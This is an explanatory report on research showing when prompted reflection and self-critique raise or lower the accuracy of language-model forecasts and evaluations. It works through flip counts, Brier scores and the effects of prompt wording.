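# When prompted reflection and self-critique make language model judgments less accurate

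## What reflection prompts are and how their effect is measured

A reflection prompt is an instruction that tells a language model to review or question an answer before settling on it. Developers use these prompts in forecasting systems, chatbots and models that grade other models' work. They take almost no effort to add and seem unlikely to do harm.

FiveThirtyNine, a forecasting bot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, has a built-in reflection prompt. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the bot forecast whether Donald Trump would win that year's US presidential election. It searched for news, summarised the key facts, weighed reasons for and against, and produced a tentative probability. The prompt then instructed it to sanity check that number and adjust it after further reasoning. The paper gives only the final forecast, 52%. If the tentative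 one had been, hypothetically, 58%, the check would have lowered it by six percentage points without any new search. Whether the check improved the forecast depends on what counts as an improvement and how many forecasts one looks at.

Such adjustments matter more now that the underlying forecasts are good. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, though the comparison extrapolates from human forecasts collected in 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance.

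### First answer, critique, revision

Reflection usually has three steps. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) prompted a model for an answer, then prompted it to review that answer and write feedback. One of their review prompts included the sentence "Review the answer carefully and report any serious problems you find." Finally, they asked the original question again with the feedback in the context. A reflection prompt like this one, which asks the model to look for faults in its own answer, is a self-critique prompt.

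A developer can also put all three steps in one instruction and collect one response. Because a language model chooses each new word based on the prompt and the text it has already written, the request for a review can then shape the first draft. The response may not contain a finished first answer, only some reasoning, some doubts about it, and a number at the end.

In the two-turn version, the model completes its answer before any mention of a review. It then receives that answer as input, along with a new message. *Certainty robustness*, a 2026 benchmark, uses the message "Are you sure?" and treats a model that then drops a correct answer as unstable or unduly deferential, since the user may seem to be hinting that something is wrong.

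A second model can write the critique instead. *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images. An expert model receives the image and the question and writes a critique. The base model then reasons through the question again, given the critique, and its new answer adds weight to a vote among the candidate answers. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) varied the source of the first answer rather than the critique. Models revised their own answers, other models' answers and human answers, while human participants revised their own answers, other people's answers and model answers. Each model or participant saw only the original task and one earlier response, so any change in accuracy had to come from the revision itself.

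### Revision with and without new evidence

Huang and colleagues define intrinsic self-correction as revising an answer with no new evidence, tool result or outside feedback. They count feedback from people, tools, knowledge sources and other models as external. Feedback from another model is a borderline case. The second model may have information that the first lacks, but it may also have looked nothing up, in which case its critique is another judgment based on the same question.

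This distinction matters in forecasting. A forecaster who learns that a candidate has withdrawn should change the forecast, but one with no new information needs another reason to change it, such as having noticed an error in the earlier reasoning. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays world events to test forecasting agents, instructs the agent not to predict a question again from scratch "unless you find specific new evidence".

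The strongest new evidence a reflection prompt can provide is the actual outcome. One prompt in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) shows a model the baseline forecast, the agent's revised forecast and the value that actually occurred. The model reads that the agent's intervention increased the error and has to write a one-sentence lesson for similar events. *ForecastCompass* (2026) includes a similar comparison method, in which a model reflects on its original forecast alongside the resolved outcome. Because the outcome is already known, this kind of reflection can only help on later questions. Improvement on those questions is not evidence that the model could have found its original mistake before the outcome was known.

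### Four instructions that people lump together

The term "reflection" covers instructions that give a model quite different tasks. For *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) wrote 38 prompts for forecasting questions, including a plain request for a probability. Four of the others correspond to the main kinds of reflection.

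The most general prompt, called metacognition, is a "think again" instruction. It tells the model to reflect on how it reached its prediction and "consider if anything was overlooked". It does not imply that the prediction is wrong or propose a method.

The self-critique prompt has the model explain its reasoning at each stage, then review the response for "potential errors or omissions". If the model finds a mistake, it must explain the mistake and provide a revised answer. If it finds none, it can leave its answer alone, though the whole task is still to search for faults.

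In a premortem, one imagines that an outcome has already happened and explains how it came about. Schoenegger and colleagues used a two-sided version. The model imagines that a year has passed and the event has definitely occurred, and traces the events that led to it. It then does the same for a world in which the event definitely did not occur, before giving its forecast. The prompt doesn't require an initial forecast, so the model may have nothing to revise.

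A counterfactual prompt instructs the model to imagine that a past event had gone differently, or how it could have. Schoenegger and colleagues tested the wording "Consider what would happen if some outcome in the past had been different", followed by a question about how this affects the prediction. The model has to choose which past event to alter and decide whether the change affects the forecast. Another of their prompts had the model imagine futures in which the event does or does not occur. That is scenario analysis, since those events are still unresolved.

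All of these differ from the reviewing that some models do without a prompt. Developers train reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, to write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps are often hidden from the user and can include reviewing earlier work. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) separates corrections that follow an explicit error from corrections that a model makes on suspicion alone. The second kind made up 22–35% of all self-corrections in the reasoning models, while standard models hardly ever produced it. A reflection prompt given to a reasoning model is therefore a request for review on top of any the model already does because of its training. If the prompt changes nothing, it may have been redundant.

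### What counts as an accurate judgment

This report covers two kinds of judgment, forecasts and evaluations. A forecast assigns a probability to an event that has not yet resolved. An evaluation assesses something that already exists, for example whether an answer is correct, how good an essay is, or whether code is safe to accept. A language model that scores, compares or approves outputs is called an LLM judge. Tao and colleagues used one to mark free-form answers to questions about time and sequence, which simple string matching could not mark.

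For evaluations with a right answer, accuracy is the percentage correct. For ratings on a scale, the size of the error matters too. Tao and colleagues had their models read 908 film reviews and estimate each reviewer's rating from 1 to 10, then took the squared difference from the true rating. If the true rating is 8, an estimate of 7 has a squared error of 1 and an estimate of 6 has a squared error of 4. Where no true rating exists, researchers can measure agreement with human experts, which is a weaker standard because experts disagree with one another.

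Forecasts need a different measure, since a probability of 52% is neither right nor wrong when the votes come in. The usual one is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ if the event happens and $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$ if it does not. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 0.149 for the human crowd and 0.208 for the best model of the time, working without a news search.

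Trump won the 2024 election. On the invented first number, FiveThirtyNine's check made its score worse, from 0.176 at 58% to 0.230 at 52%. Had the tentative figure been 46%, the same final answer would have been an improvement, from 0.292. But a single result is a poor guide to whether the check was sensible. If an event has a true chance $q$, a forecast of $p$ scores on average

$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

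The first term is luck that no forecaster can remove. Revising the forecast changes only the second term, which shrinks as the forecast moves closer to $q$. Going from 58% to 52% helps on average if the true chance was below 55% and hurts if it was above. Nobody can observe the true chance for a single election, so researchers need many questions to tell whether revision helps.

Measuring the effect of a reflection prompt also requires a baseline. In their first study, Schoenegger and colleagues used 100 yes-or-no questions and four models. For each question and model, they subtracted the plain prompt's Brier score from the reflection prompt's score, so a negative difference meant that the added instruction had helped. Pairing the scores this way keeps hard questions from hiding a small effect. Two-turn experiments can compare a model's first and second answers directly, which also shows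 how many answers changed and in which direction. Because three steps use more computation than one, Huang and colleagues add that a fair test must also compare reflection with other uses of the extra model calls, such as sampling several independent answers and taking a majority vote.

**Calibration** is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency with which events happen. For a well-calibrated forecaster, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. Calibration is easy to confuse with accuracy. In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) tested models on 310 cases of armed conflict, in which violence escalated 21% of the time. A forecaster who answered 21% in every case would have been perfectly calibrated over the whole set and earned a Brier score of 0.166, which looks respectable, without distinguishing the fortnights when violence escalated from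 those when it did not. Some studies therefore report calibration error separately. They group forecasts by stated probability and average the gaps between those probabilities and the observed frequencies. A prompt that makes a model more cautious can narrow these gaps without helping it distinguish one case from another.

**Anchoring** is the pull of an earlier value or answer, called the anchor, on a later judgment. The anchor might be a market price quoted in the question, a colleague's guess, or the model's own first answer if that answer is in the text during the second pass. Staying close to a good first answer is reasonable, but anchoring is a problem when the earlier value gets more weight than the evidence behind it deserves. For example, a model might find a serious flaw in its argument for 58% and then move only to 57%. To counter anchoring, Schoenegger and colleagues wrote a prompt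 that told models to make sure the prediction was "not influenced by initial values or assumptions".

### Why people expected reflection to help

People often catch mistakes by revising drafts and checking sums. Tao and colleagues draw on psychological research that splits effective revision into the ability to detect that something is wrong and the ability to produce something better. A model that can solve a problem might seem to have both. Nemkova and Indukuri call asking a model to reflect "the intuitive remedy" for an uncertain forecast.

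Two papers from 2023 supported this intuition with experiments. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan and colleagues had one model write an answer, comment on it and use the comments to rewrite it. They reported that scores on a constrained-writing benchmark rose from 44 to 67. In *Reflexion*, Shinn and colleagues had an agent write a critique after each attempt at a task and keep it for the next attempt. Du (2026) reports in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* that Reflexion solved 91% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, while GPT-4 alone solved 80%.

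Huang and colleagues pointed out that Reflexion's question-answering experiments used the correct answers to guide revision, so those experiments did not test intrinsic self-correction. A developer who already has the correct answers also has little need for the model. They asked why a model that can correct its answer does not give the correct one in the first place. When they withheld the correct answers, having the model revise its responses often lowered accuracy.

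## How a second pass gains and loses accuracy

Suppose a model answers a set of questions, reads a reflection prompt, and answers them all again. Answers that are right both times or wrong both times don't change accuracy. A **helpful flip** turns a wrong answer into a correct one, and a **harmful flip** turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The net change in correct answers is the number of helpful flips minus the number of harmful flips.

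Scores before and after revision can hide most of the gains and losses in accuracy. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4's score on 200 maths word problems fell from 191 to 183 after one round of self-correction. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) works out which combinations of corrections and new errors could have produced that fall. The model may have changed eight correct answers to wrong ones and corrected none, or it may have corrected all nine of its original mistakes and got 17 other answers wrong. These cases would reflect very different abilities to review answers, but the two scores alone can't distinguish between them.

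### The break-even condition

Two rates make flips comparable across models. The **recovery rate**, $R$, is the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes correct. The **harm rate**, $H$, is the share of initially correct answers that revision makes wrong. If initial accuracy is $A$, a fraction $1-A$ of the answers start out wrong and revision repairs $R$ of those. A fraction $A$ start out right and revision spoils $H$ of those. The change in accuracy is therefore

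$$\Delta = (1-A)R - AH$$

Revision helps when the first term is larger than the second, which means

$$\frac{R}{H} > \frac{A}{1-A}$$

The right-hand side is the number of correct answers the model starts with for each wrong one. At 75% accuracy this ratio is 3, so the recovery rate has to be more than three times the harm rate. At 95% it is 19. Reitich points out that a model at 95% will lose accuracy if it changes more than one in 19 of its correct answers to wrong ones, even if it fixes every mistake. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, give the same threshold as a rule for when to keep revising.

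Better models have more to lose from a second pass because they have more correct answers to spoil and fewer mistakes to repair. Their mistakes may also be harder to repair. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older models 500 of the more complex problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. DeepSeek-Chat, which got 94% right, repaired five of its 30 errors (17%) when asked to check its work. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, which got 66% and 70% right, repaired 27% and 29%. Li suggests that weaker models make more arithmetic slips, which are easy to catch, while stronger ones more often misread the problem. That is plausible, but DeepSeek-Chat made so few errors that its true repair rate could easily match the others'.

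A second pass would be worthless if the model ignored its first answer and drew a new one with the same chance $A$ of being right. Its recovery rate would be $A$ and its harm rate $1-A$, which is exactly break-even, so accuracy would stay the same even though many answers would change.

One result in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a pure redraw, in which the second answer doesn't depend on the first. Claude Haiku 4.5 initially got 11% of the multiple-choice questions right on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. After critiquing its answers, it overturned 77% of the correct ones and corrected 12% of the wrong ones, compared with the 89% and 11% expected from a pure redraw. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points, which was not statistically significant, and it could rise only because there were so few correct answers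 to lose.

A model that is already accurate can still gain from a second pass if it spoils very few of its correct answers. Gemini 3 Pro Preview started at 81% on the open-ended part of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. It corrected only 9% of its errors, but it spoiled only about 0.5% of its correct answers and ended at 82.3%. Stav and colleagues saw their largest gains on logic puzzles where the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. These puzzles are hard to solve, but checking a solution is mechanical. None of the five models changed a correct answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of them, and Gemini's accuracy rose from 97% to 100%.

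### What happened to 29 models

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted flips for 29 open-weight models that answered questions from three benchmarks and then revised their answers without new information. The benchmarks were BoolQ, with 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages; the GSM8K test set, with 1,319 problems; and Corr2Cause, with 2,246 questions about whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. Not every model has a result on every benchmark, so there are 82 combinations of model and benchmark, which Zhang calls settings.

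Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in just under half of all settings: 20 of 28 on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Many of the losses were small. On BoolQ, 12 of the 20 were less than one percentage point. At the other extreme, Devstral-2-123B fell from 91.4% on BoolQ, the highest initial accuracy of any model on that dataset, to 30.5%. Random guessing would score about 50% on yes-or-no questions, so bad judgment alone is unlikely to explain the drop. Zhang's scoring counts unreadable answers as wrong, so a formatting failure may account for much of it.

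Two settings show how the formula works. Zhang gives these counts:

| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 186 | 2,762 |
| Harmful flips | 44 | 159 |
| Helpful flips | 381 | 122 |
| Wrong both times | 708 | 227 |
| Initial accuracy | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Harm rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Recovery rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

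The small model started with $186+44=230$ correct answers and 1,089 wrong ones. Its harm rate is $44/230$ and its recovery rate is $381/1{,}089$. The formula gives

$$0.826 \times 0.350 - 0.174 \times 0.191 = 0.289 - 0.033 \approx 0.255$$

The large model started with 2,921 correct answers and 349 wrong ones, so

$$0.107 \times 0.350 - 0.893 \times 0.054 = 0.037 - 0.049 \approx -0.011$$

Both models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, but the large model was far less likely to change a correct answer to a wrong one. It still lost accuracy because it started with more than eight correct answers for every wrong one and was only 6.4 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a correct one to a wrong one. The loss is small, though Zhang's 95% interval, from −2.1 to −0.1 points, just excludes zero.

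The small model's starting score may understate its ability. Reitich measured 71.8% on the same 1,319 problems for Llama 3.2, a model from the same family. In one GSM8K run that Zhang documents in detail, the model had only 256 tokens, or word fragments, for each answer. If Llama-3.1-8B had a similar limit, many of its "mistakes" may have been unfinished or badly formatted answers, and the second pass may have let it finish them. That wouldn't change the arithmetic of the flips, but the 25.5-point gain would be poor evidence that the model noticed errors in its reasoning.

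The wording of the request also matters. Zhang gave 11 models five different reflection prompts on BoolQ, holding their first answers fixed so that only the revision could differ. The neutral prompt told the model to check its answer for internal consistency and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two prompts urged the model to keep its answer, one more strongly than the other, and two urged it to switch if its reasoning had any plausible weakness. Average accuracy fell under all five. It fell least under the neutral prompt, and the stronger push to switch added more harmful flips than helpful ones, presumably because it suggested that something was wrong. Oddly, the two "stay" prompts did worse than the neutral one. Zhang reports no uncertainty intervals for this comparison, so the ranking of the gentler prompts may be due to chance.

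### Deciding when to revise

If revision repairs some answers and spoils others, one could try to revise only the answers that need it. Zhang trained small classifiers, called gates, to choose them. Before any revision, a gate predicts whether revising will help, using signals such as how much probability the model gave its first answer, how long the response was, and whether it had a readable final line. The model revises if the gate predicts that it will help. Otherwise it keeps the first answer, which also saves the computation needed to generate a second.

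A gate has to beat both never revising and always revising. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% at first, 72.3% when it always revised, and 86.0% with the gate. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B scored 17.4% at first, 43.0% when it always revised, and 43.6% with the gate, so the gate added only 0.6 points over always revising.

Sometimes a gate blocked revisions that would have helped. On Corr2Cause, Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy rose from 56.1% to 83.7% when it always revised, but stayed at 56.1% with the gate. Gates beat both simple policies in 19 of the 25 BoolQ settings where they produced a result, but in only 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause. The typical gain over the first answer was half a percentage point or less.

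Zhang also recorded a choice among the three policies for each setting. The chosen policy still did worse than the first answers in 10 of the 82 settings. All of these comparisons give harmful and helpful flips equal weight, which may not suit a system where one kind of error is more serious.

Zhang acknowledges further reasons to treat the gate results as exploratory. Zhang rechecks individual answers for only two GSM8K settings. In one, OLMo-3-7B got 533 problems right both before and after, with no flips, because the procedure kept the first answer unless the model gave a clear instruction to change it. In the other, Phi-4-reasoning-plus had 27 helpful and 31 harmful flips, but about half of its first attempts ran out of tokens before the reasoning was complete.

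For most of the gates, Zhang could not confirm that the test questions were separate from those used to build the gates. Some earlier versions of the training code chose cut-offs on the same data used to report results, which tends to make a classifier look better than it is. The records are also inconsistent. One summary shows Llama-3.1-70B falling from about 35.5% to 8.3% on GSM8K, while another shows it rising to 36.1%. The panel also excludes the leading commercial models. The flip counts are still useful as worked examples, but a new gate would have to be tested on fresh questions before anyone could expect it to match the gains in these tables.

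### What happens after many rounds

A developer who sees a gain from one round may be tempted to ask for another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, worked out what should happen if the recovery and harm rates stay the same in every round. Accuracy after round $t$ then depends only on accuracy after the round before:

$$A_t = (1-H)A_{t-1} + R(1-A_{t-1})$$

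It stops moving once helpful and harmful flips balance, that is, when $(1-A)R = AH$. Solving for $A$ gives the limit

$$L = \frac{R}{R+H}$$

Each round multiplies the remaining distance from this limit by the same factor, so

$$A_t = L + (1-R-H)^t(A_0-L)$$

The limit $L$ is also the break-even accuracy from the single-round formula, so a model that starts below it improves and one that starts above it gets worse.

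For Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, the limit is $L = 0.350/(0.350+0.054)$, or about 86.5%. Accuracy starts above this, at 89.3%, so it should fall. The first round lowered it to 88.2%, and at constant rates the next two would lower it to 87.5% and then 87.1%. At the limit, each round would still make about 4.7% of the answers wrong and correct another 4.7%, leaving accuracy unchanged. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the limit is 64.7%, and a second round should raise accuracy from 43.0% to 54.7% and a third to 60.1%. Zhang ran only one round, so everything after the first round is extrapolated.

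People have drawn opposite lessons from this model. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) uses it to argue for many rounds on hard problems. If the recovery rate is higher than the harm rate, $L$ is above 50%, and most answers eventually become correct. A limit just above 50% would be a large gain for a language model that starts at 10% accuracy, but a large loss for one that starts at 89%. Yang and colleagues concluded that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", because the limits they measured were not very high.

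### Do the rates stay constant?

Yang and colleagues tested their theory on eight models and eight datasets, though not on every combination. They estimated the two rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy in later rounds. The predictions closely matched the results of five actual rounds. For Llama3-8B, the rates hardly changed from round to round. The researchers also set that model's initial accuracy to values from 0% to 100% by choosing which answers it was given first, and it ended up at about the same accuracy each time. When they used the prompt "Are you sure?" on GSM8K, its accuracy fell towards a limit below its starting point, as the formula allows. In each round the model was given only its latest answer, so constant rates are more plausible here than in a long conversation, where the context includes all its earlier attempts.

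*MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same limit and compares it with the accuracy that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model reached on five maths benchmarks. The two differed by 2.88 percentage points on average. The difference was at most 0.1 points on three benchmarks, so it averaged about seven on the other two. Even the close matches are weaker evidence than they seem if the rates come from the same long run as the final accuracy. Once accuracy levels off, helpful and harmful flips must be nearly equal in number, and that alone makes $R/(R+H)$ nearly equal to the accuracy.

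Results from other procedures fit less well. *SEPAL* (2026) has a team of models revise its answers after feedback from a critic. Accuracy started at 72.59%. In the first round, 6.50% of all answers went from wrong to right and 3.19% went from right to wrong, which gives a recovery rate of 23.7% and a harm rate of 4.4%. If those rates had stayed constant, accuracy would have reached about 81.2% after four rounds, but it reached only 76.3%. Almost 90% of the total gain came in the first round. A team with a critic differs from a model rereading its own work, and the figures average over several datasets, but rounding is unlikely to explain a five-point gap.

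If each round in Li's data repaired the same share of the remaining errors and undid no earlier repairs, three rounds would fix 61% of GPT-3.5's errors, 64% of Claude 3 Haiku's and 42% of DeepSeek-Chat's. They actually fixed 68%, 61% and 20%. The two weaker models come fairly close to the prediction, but DeepSeek-Chat, the strongest, stopped improving after the first round. This test is rough because the three-round procedure also asked the models to verify their solutions, so its prompts differed from those in the single round.

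A likely reason for the slowdown is that some errors are easier to fix than others. Suppose there are 100 wrong answers, of which 50 have a 60% chance of being fixed in each round and 50 have no chance. The first round fixes about 30. Of the 70 that remain, 20 are fixable, and the second round fixes about 12 of them. The recovery rate falls from 30% to 17%, even though each remaining answer's chance of being fixed is the same as before. Correct answers can follow the same pattern if the least stable ones change in early rounds and leave mostly stable ones for later rounds.

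*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* reports this kind of pattern in programming. Three models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, tried to repair their own failed programs up to ten times. A failed program was 36 times more likely to recover if another first attempt at the same task had passed. The first repair brought 53% of the total gain. When the models saw only a critique and not their full history, they produced the same wrong program ten times in about 38% of the cases that never recovered. For those tasks, the recovery rate was effectively zero from the start.

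Constant rates also imply that accuracy moves in only one direction, unless the two rates add up to more than 100%. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), when Qwen3-8B always accepted the new answer, it improved for two rounds and then got slightly worse in the third, though the drop is small enough to be noise. Qwen3-4B improved in all three rounds.

Rates measured on one set of questions may not carry over to another. Reitich had one model solve arithmetic problems again while showing it another model's worked solution. Rates from one sample predicted accuracy on a fresh sample to within 0.8 points on average when the mix of simple and complex problems stayed the same. When Reitich changed the mix so that all the problems had the same complexity, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level of complexity reduced it to 3.8 points.

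The single-round formula is exact for the questions it describes, but the multi-round limit is a rough forecast. The 86.5% figure for Llama-3.1-70B suggests that more rounds of the same prompt are unlikely to recover the accuracy lost in the first, but how far accuracy would fall is much less certain.

### Probabilities and ratings

A second pass can change the accuracy of a forecast or rating without reversing the judgment. If a model lowers its probability from 90% to 80%, it still predicts the event, so a count of right and wrong answers would show no change. When Tao and colleagues asked five models to reconsider their estimates of film reviewers' scores, the mean squared error rose by 5% to 29% for all five. The researchers think the second estimates drifted towards each model's default rating. The same drift mostly helped when models revised ratings made by people, whose first guesses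 were less accurate on average, so whether it does harm depends on how accurate the first estimate was.

For probabilities the condition is exact. When a forecast moves from $p$ to $r$ and the true chance is $q$, the luck term in the expected Brier score cancels, and the expected change is

$$(r-q)^2-(p-q)^2$$

A negative result is an improvement. Suppose a reflection prompt makes a model more cautious, and every forecast of 90% becomes 80%. The effect depends on how often those events really happen:

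| How often the events happen | Expected score at 90% | Expected score at 80% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.25 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| 85% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.10 | +0.01 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.07 | +0.02 |

Shifting forecasts from 90% to 80% improves the average Brier score by 0.03 for an overconfident forecaster whose 90% events happen 70% of the time. It worsens the score by 0.01 for a well-calibrated forecaster, and by 0.02 for an underconfident one whose 90% events happen 95% of the time. The shift helps when these events happen less than 85% of the time, which is the midpoint between the two forecasts. A developer with past forecasts and outcomes can check this before adding the prompt, since the average effect of a uniform shift depends only on how often the events given 90% came true.

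The size of the shift also matters. If the true chance is 70%, lowering an estimate from 90% to 70% is ideal and improves the expected score by 0.04. Lowering it to 50% brings no improvement, because 50% is as far from 70% as 90% is. A prompt that encourages doubt can therefore move an overconfident estimate in the right direction without making it more accurate.

Revisions unrelated to the truth make forecasts worse on average. Suppose a second pass moves each forecast up or down by ten points at random. Some forecasts land closer to the true chance and others further away, but because the Brier score squares errors, the bad moves raise it more than the good ones lower it. The expected score rises by $0.1^2 = 0.01$, whether or not the forecaster was well calibrated. The increase is the same as when the well-calibrated forecaster lowers every 90% forecast to 80%, even though the random moves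 leave the average forecast unchanged.

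## Prompts that suggest a mistake has been made

The harm rate depends on what the reflection prompt implies as well as on the model. A developer who writes "find the problems with your answer" may only want a careful check, but people usually make that request when there is a problem. If the model treats the request as evidence of an error, it may abandon a correct answer without finding anything wrong with it.

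*Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. GPT-3.5 had to choose where one can find a snake in tall grass: a tree, a jar, pet shops, a field or a tropical forest. It correctly chose the field. The researchers then tried two ways of asking it to review its answer.

| | Leading wording | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| Review instruction | "find problems with your answer" | "verify whether the response above provides the most appropriate answer" |
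| Content of the review | A field is correct, but snakes also live in forests and near water | Snakes also live in trees and forests, but the question mentions tall grass |
| Final instruction | Use those problems to improve the answer | Use the responses so far to answer the original question |
| Final answer | Tropical forest (wrong) | Field (correct) |

Both reviews contain the same fact, that snakes live in other places too. The model never found an error, but the leading wording required it to report a problem, so it presented this fact as one, even though it still preferred the field at that point. The model then generated its final answer from text that included the supposed problem, and the instruction to improve the answer added pressure to change it.

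A request to "find the problem" is evidence of a mistake if users are more likely to send it after a wrong answer than after a right one. Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being right, or odds of 4 to 1. If users are three times as likely to send the request after a wrong answer, the odds should fall to 4 to 3, or a 57% chance. But if a developer builds the request into a system that sends it after every answer, it carries no information about whether the answer is right, and the chance should stay at 80%. The prompt usually doesn't show which case applies.

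### Early gains that relied on the correct answers

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested self-correction on benchmarks where earlier researchers had reported large gains. For one of these, CommonSenseQA, they used 1,221 everyday-knowledge questions with five options each. They first followed the earlier procedure, in which the experimenter compares each answer with the correct one and stops the revision once they match. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. When they removed this check and let the model decide whether to keep its answer, accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round.

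The check makes the harm rate zero, because no correct answer ever goes to review. It also makes the leading prompt true, since the model receives "find problems" only when its answer is wrong. This helps a lot on a multiple-choice test. If GPT-3.5 had guessed among the options it had not yet tried, the two allowed rounds would have fixed half of its errors on average and raised accuracy to 87.9%. The actual procedure scored only 1.8 points higher.

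Without the check, all four models scored below their first answers after two rounds on every benchmark. Some drops were small. GPT-4-Turbo lost one percentage point on CommonSenseQA, or two questions out of 200, while Llama-2 fell from 64% to 36.5% on the same benchmark. Huang and colleagues suggest that CommonSenseQA is especially vulnerable because its wrong options often seem somewhat relevant, so a model looking for an alternative will find a plausible one, which fits the tropical forest example.

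The gain that Self-Refine reported on constrained writing, from 44 to 67, came instead from a review prompt that described the task more fully than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

### What a few words change

Huang and colleagues suspected that their prompts might push models towards changing their answers. Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Self-Reflection Outcome is Sensitive to Prompt Construction*. They took four kinds of review prompt from published studies and reworded each so that it no longer asked for faults. Llama-3 8B initially got 64.4% right on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects.

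| Fault-finding wording | Reworded version | Harm rate | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What's the problem with the response below?" | "Verify that the response below is correct" | 18.9% → 7.6% | 57.8% → 63.5% |
| Say whether the response is wrong and, if so, what is wrong | Say whether it is correct and, if so, what is correct | 40.4% → 29.8% | 47.4% → 53.6% |
| "review and critique" | "review and appraise" | 23.4% → 21.3% | 55.6% → 57.5% |
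| Examine the response "to identify any errors" | Examine the response | 32.5% → 27.3% | 53.2% → 54.3% |

Every rewording lowered the harm rate and raised accuracy, but none brought accuracy back to 64.4%. The last reworded prompt did not mention errors and only told the model to examine its response carefully and give detailed feedback, but it still led the model to change more than a quarter of its correct answers to wrong ones.

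The accuracy figures also imply how many mistakes each prompt fixed. In the first pair, the fault-finding prompt fixed about 16% of the wrong answers and the reworded one about 11%. Removing the suggestion of a problem therefore led to fewer fixes, but it prevented a much larger number of correct answers from being changed to wrong ones.

A second experiment found a sharper contrast between two prompts. One told the model that it could identify mistakes and should check whether the answer was wrong. The other told it that it could verify correctness and should verify that the answer was correct. Llama-3's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82.5% to 64.3% with the first prompt and was 82.6% with the second.

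The second prompt also biases the model, this time towards keeping its answer. The researchers therefore wrote a balanced prompt as well, which told the model to check whether its answer was "wrong or correct". Reviewing answers with this prompt changed accuracy very little, from 64.1% to 65.2% on MMLU, from 82.5% to 81.3% on GSM8K, and from 76.1% to 76.3% on CommonSenseQA.

In a later version of the paper, the researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.2 and found that the best prompt for one model could be the worst for another. A developer therefore can't pick a safe wording from a list like the one above without testing it on the model they plan to use.

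### Reliable answers and hard questions

Repeatedly asking a model to revise its answer may imply that its last attempt failed. To avoid this, Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024), in *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, had GPT-3.5 write four separate answers to each question, critique each one, and then give a final answer based on all four answers and critiques. A control version left out the critiques.

The critiques raised an automatic quality score from 60.7 to 72.8 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, but lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 76.2% on HotpotQA, whose questions require several linked facts. Since the procedure was the same on both, the wording of the prompt can't be the only thing that matters.

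The researchers suspected that two other factors mattered, how reliable the model's first answers were and how hard people found the question. These are difficult to separate because a model rarely gets easy questions wrong. To separate them, the researchers simulated misunderstandings by altering a question slightly, collecting the model's answers to the altered version, and presenting them as answers to the original. This gave them easy questions with mostly wrong answers.

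With ten candidate answers per question, critiques helped only when few of the candidates were correct. They stopped helping once about 20% were correct for easy questions, 30% for medium ones and 50% for hard ones. This is partly because the critiques made the model less likely to agree with the majority of its candidates, which helps when most of them are wrong and hurts when most are right. That doesn't explain why the threshold is higher for harder questions.

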